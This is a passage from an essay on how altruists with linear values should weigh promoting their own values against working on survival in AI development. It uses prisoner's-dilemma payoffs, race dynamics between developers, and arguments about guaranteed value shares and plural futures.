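In the 2022 exchange with Clymer, one commenter objected that a plan to promote utilitarian values instead of preventing extinction amounted to defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. Utilitarians would let everyone else work on survival while they promoted their own values. If every other moral and religious group did the same, they might all go extinct.

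To put numbers on this, suppose ten groups with linear values each have a tenth of the influence, and humanity has an 80% chance of surviving. Any group can stop working on survival and promote its own values. This multiplies its weight relative to the other groups by 1.5, but lowers everyone's chance of survival by five percentage points. The expected value for one group is:

| | The other nine work on survival | The other nine promote their values |
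|---|---|---|
| It works on survival | 0.080 | 0.024 |
| It promotes its values | 0.107 | 0.030 |

Each group gets more by promoting its own values, whatever the others do. But if all ten do so, each gets 0.030 instead of 0.080. In this example, a group should therefore hold back if it thinks there is more than about a 35% chance that promoting its own values would lead the other nine to do the same.

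Steeply concave returns can remove the dilemma. In the earlier bargain with an easily satisfied majority, a 10% weight was worth 0.93, and multiplying the weight by 1.5 adds almost nothing to that value. A group with that curve gets about 0.75 if everyone works on survival and only about 0.70 if it alone promotes its values, so it should cooperate even if nobody would notice a defection.

Clymer accepted that altruists might have reasons to compromise with other moral views, but replied that they should still be guided by their own values, within cooperative constraints. Doing what an AI's programmers intend might be a poor way to promote those values. A later comment distinguished between jumping straight to a favoured conclusion and aiming for a process that could find better values and win wide support. This distinction also seems right for altruists with linear values. They can argue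 openly for their views, persuade developers and bargain hard. But they shouldn't use tactics that would be disastrous if every group used them, such as secretly training a model to favour their views or neglecting safety to win a race.

As Mau pointed out, plural aims can also make a race less dangerous by making losing less bad. Suppose two AI developers are equally likely to win, and one can raise its chance to 60% by skipping safety work that protects everyone. If the winner takes everything, skipping the work benefits that developer as long as it adds less than about a 17% risk of catastrophe. If both have promised to give the loser's values a 30% share, that limit falls to about 7% with linear returns and 4% on the square-root curve. The promises reduce the danger only if each developer believes the other's.

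### What spreading can cost

Each linear view added to the mixture takes resources from the others. If ten such views share influence equally and an eleventh joins, each share falls from 10% to about 9%. An altruist who accepts that 9% instead of a 20% chance of total influence gives up more than half of their expected share. So it matters which values a developer includes. Bostrom excludes anything that plausibly contains evil or anti-human values. Altruists with linear values also have reason to be careful about adding rival views on which more resources are always better.

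Guaranteed shares can preserve moral error as well. If a charter gives every existing moral view a permanent share, people who later change their minds can't move the resources to a better view. The rule that protects an altruist's 10% would also stop them from gaining any of the other 90% through persuasion. It would be safer to guarantee shares to people, who can change how they use them, or to give the charter an expiry date.

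Caution might also replace a real chance of an excellent future with a secure but mediocre one. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a world government that would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism, but would make the future 5% less valuable by reducing cultural and moral diversity and increasing authoritarian control. Relative to a future with neither the risk nor the government, expected value is 99% without the government and 95% with it. Maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome would still mean choosing the government.

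Altruists who only try to guarantee themselves *some* share could make the same mistake. If they have a 90% chance of a 10% share and can trade it for a guaranteed 5%, they should usually refuse. Even on the square-root curve, the trade would lower expected value from 0.28 to 0.22.

Excellent futures may also need someone to aim for them. Forethought compares them to aircraft, which are common because engineers aim for flight, even though very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies. If AI values left out everything controversial, there might be nobody aiming for an excellent future. This is a reason to include people with ambitious moral aims in a plural arrangement and to let them pursue those aims with their own share.

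On the saturation view, a theory that MacAskill has been developing, variety is good in itself, so a mixture of values might not be mediocre. An altruist who accepts this view might prefer a world with several sets of values to one filled with their favourite kind of life.

Even a concentrated strategy should include giving easily satisfied people what they need, because this takes so few resources. If altruists promise to leave the Milky Way to everyone else, they give up only one of the roughly 20 billion galaxies within reach. With linear returns, the promise is worth making if it raises a 20% chance of winning everything else by even a millionth of a percentage point. It could raise that chance by much more, because other people would have less reason to resist, but only if they believe the altruists would keep the promise after winning.
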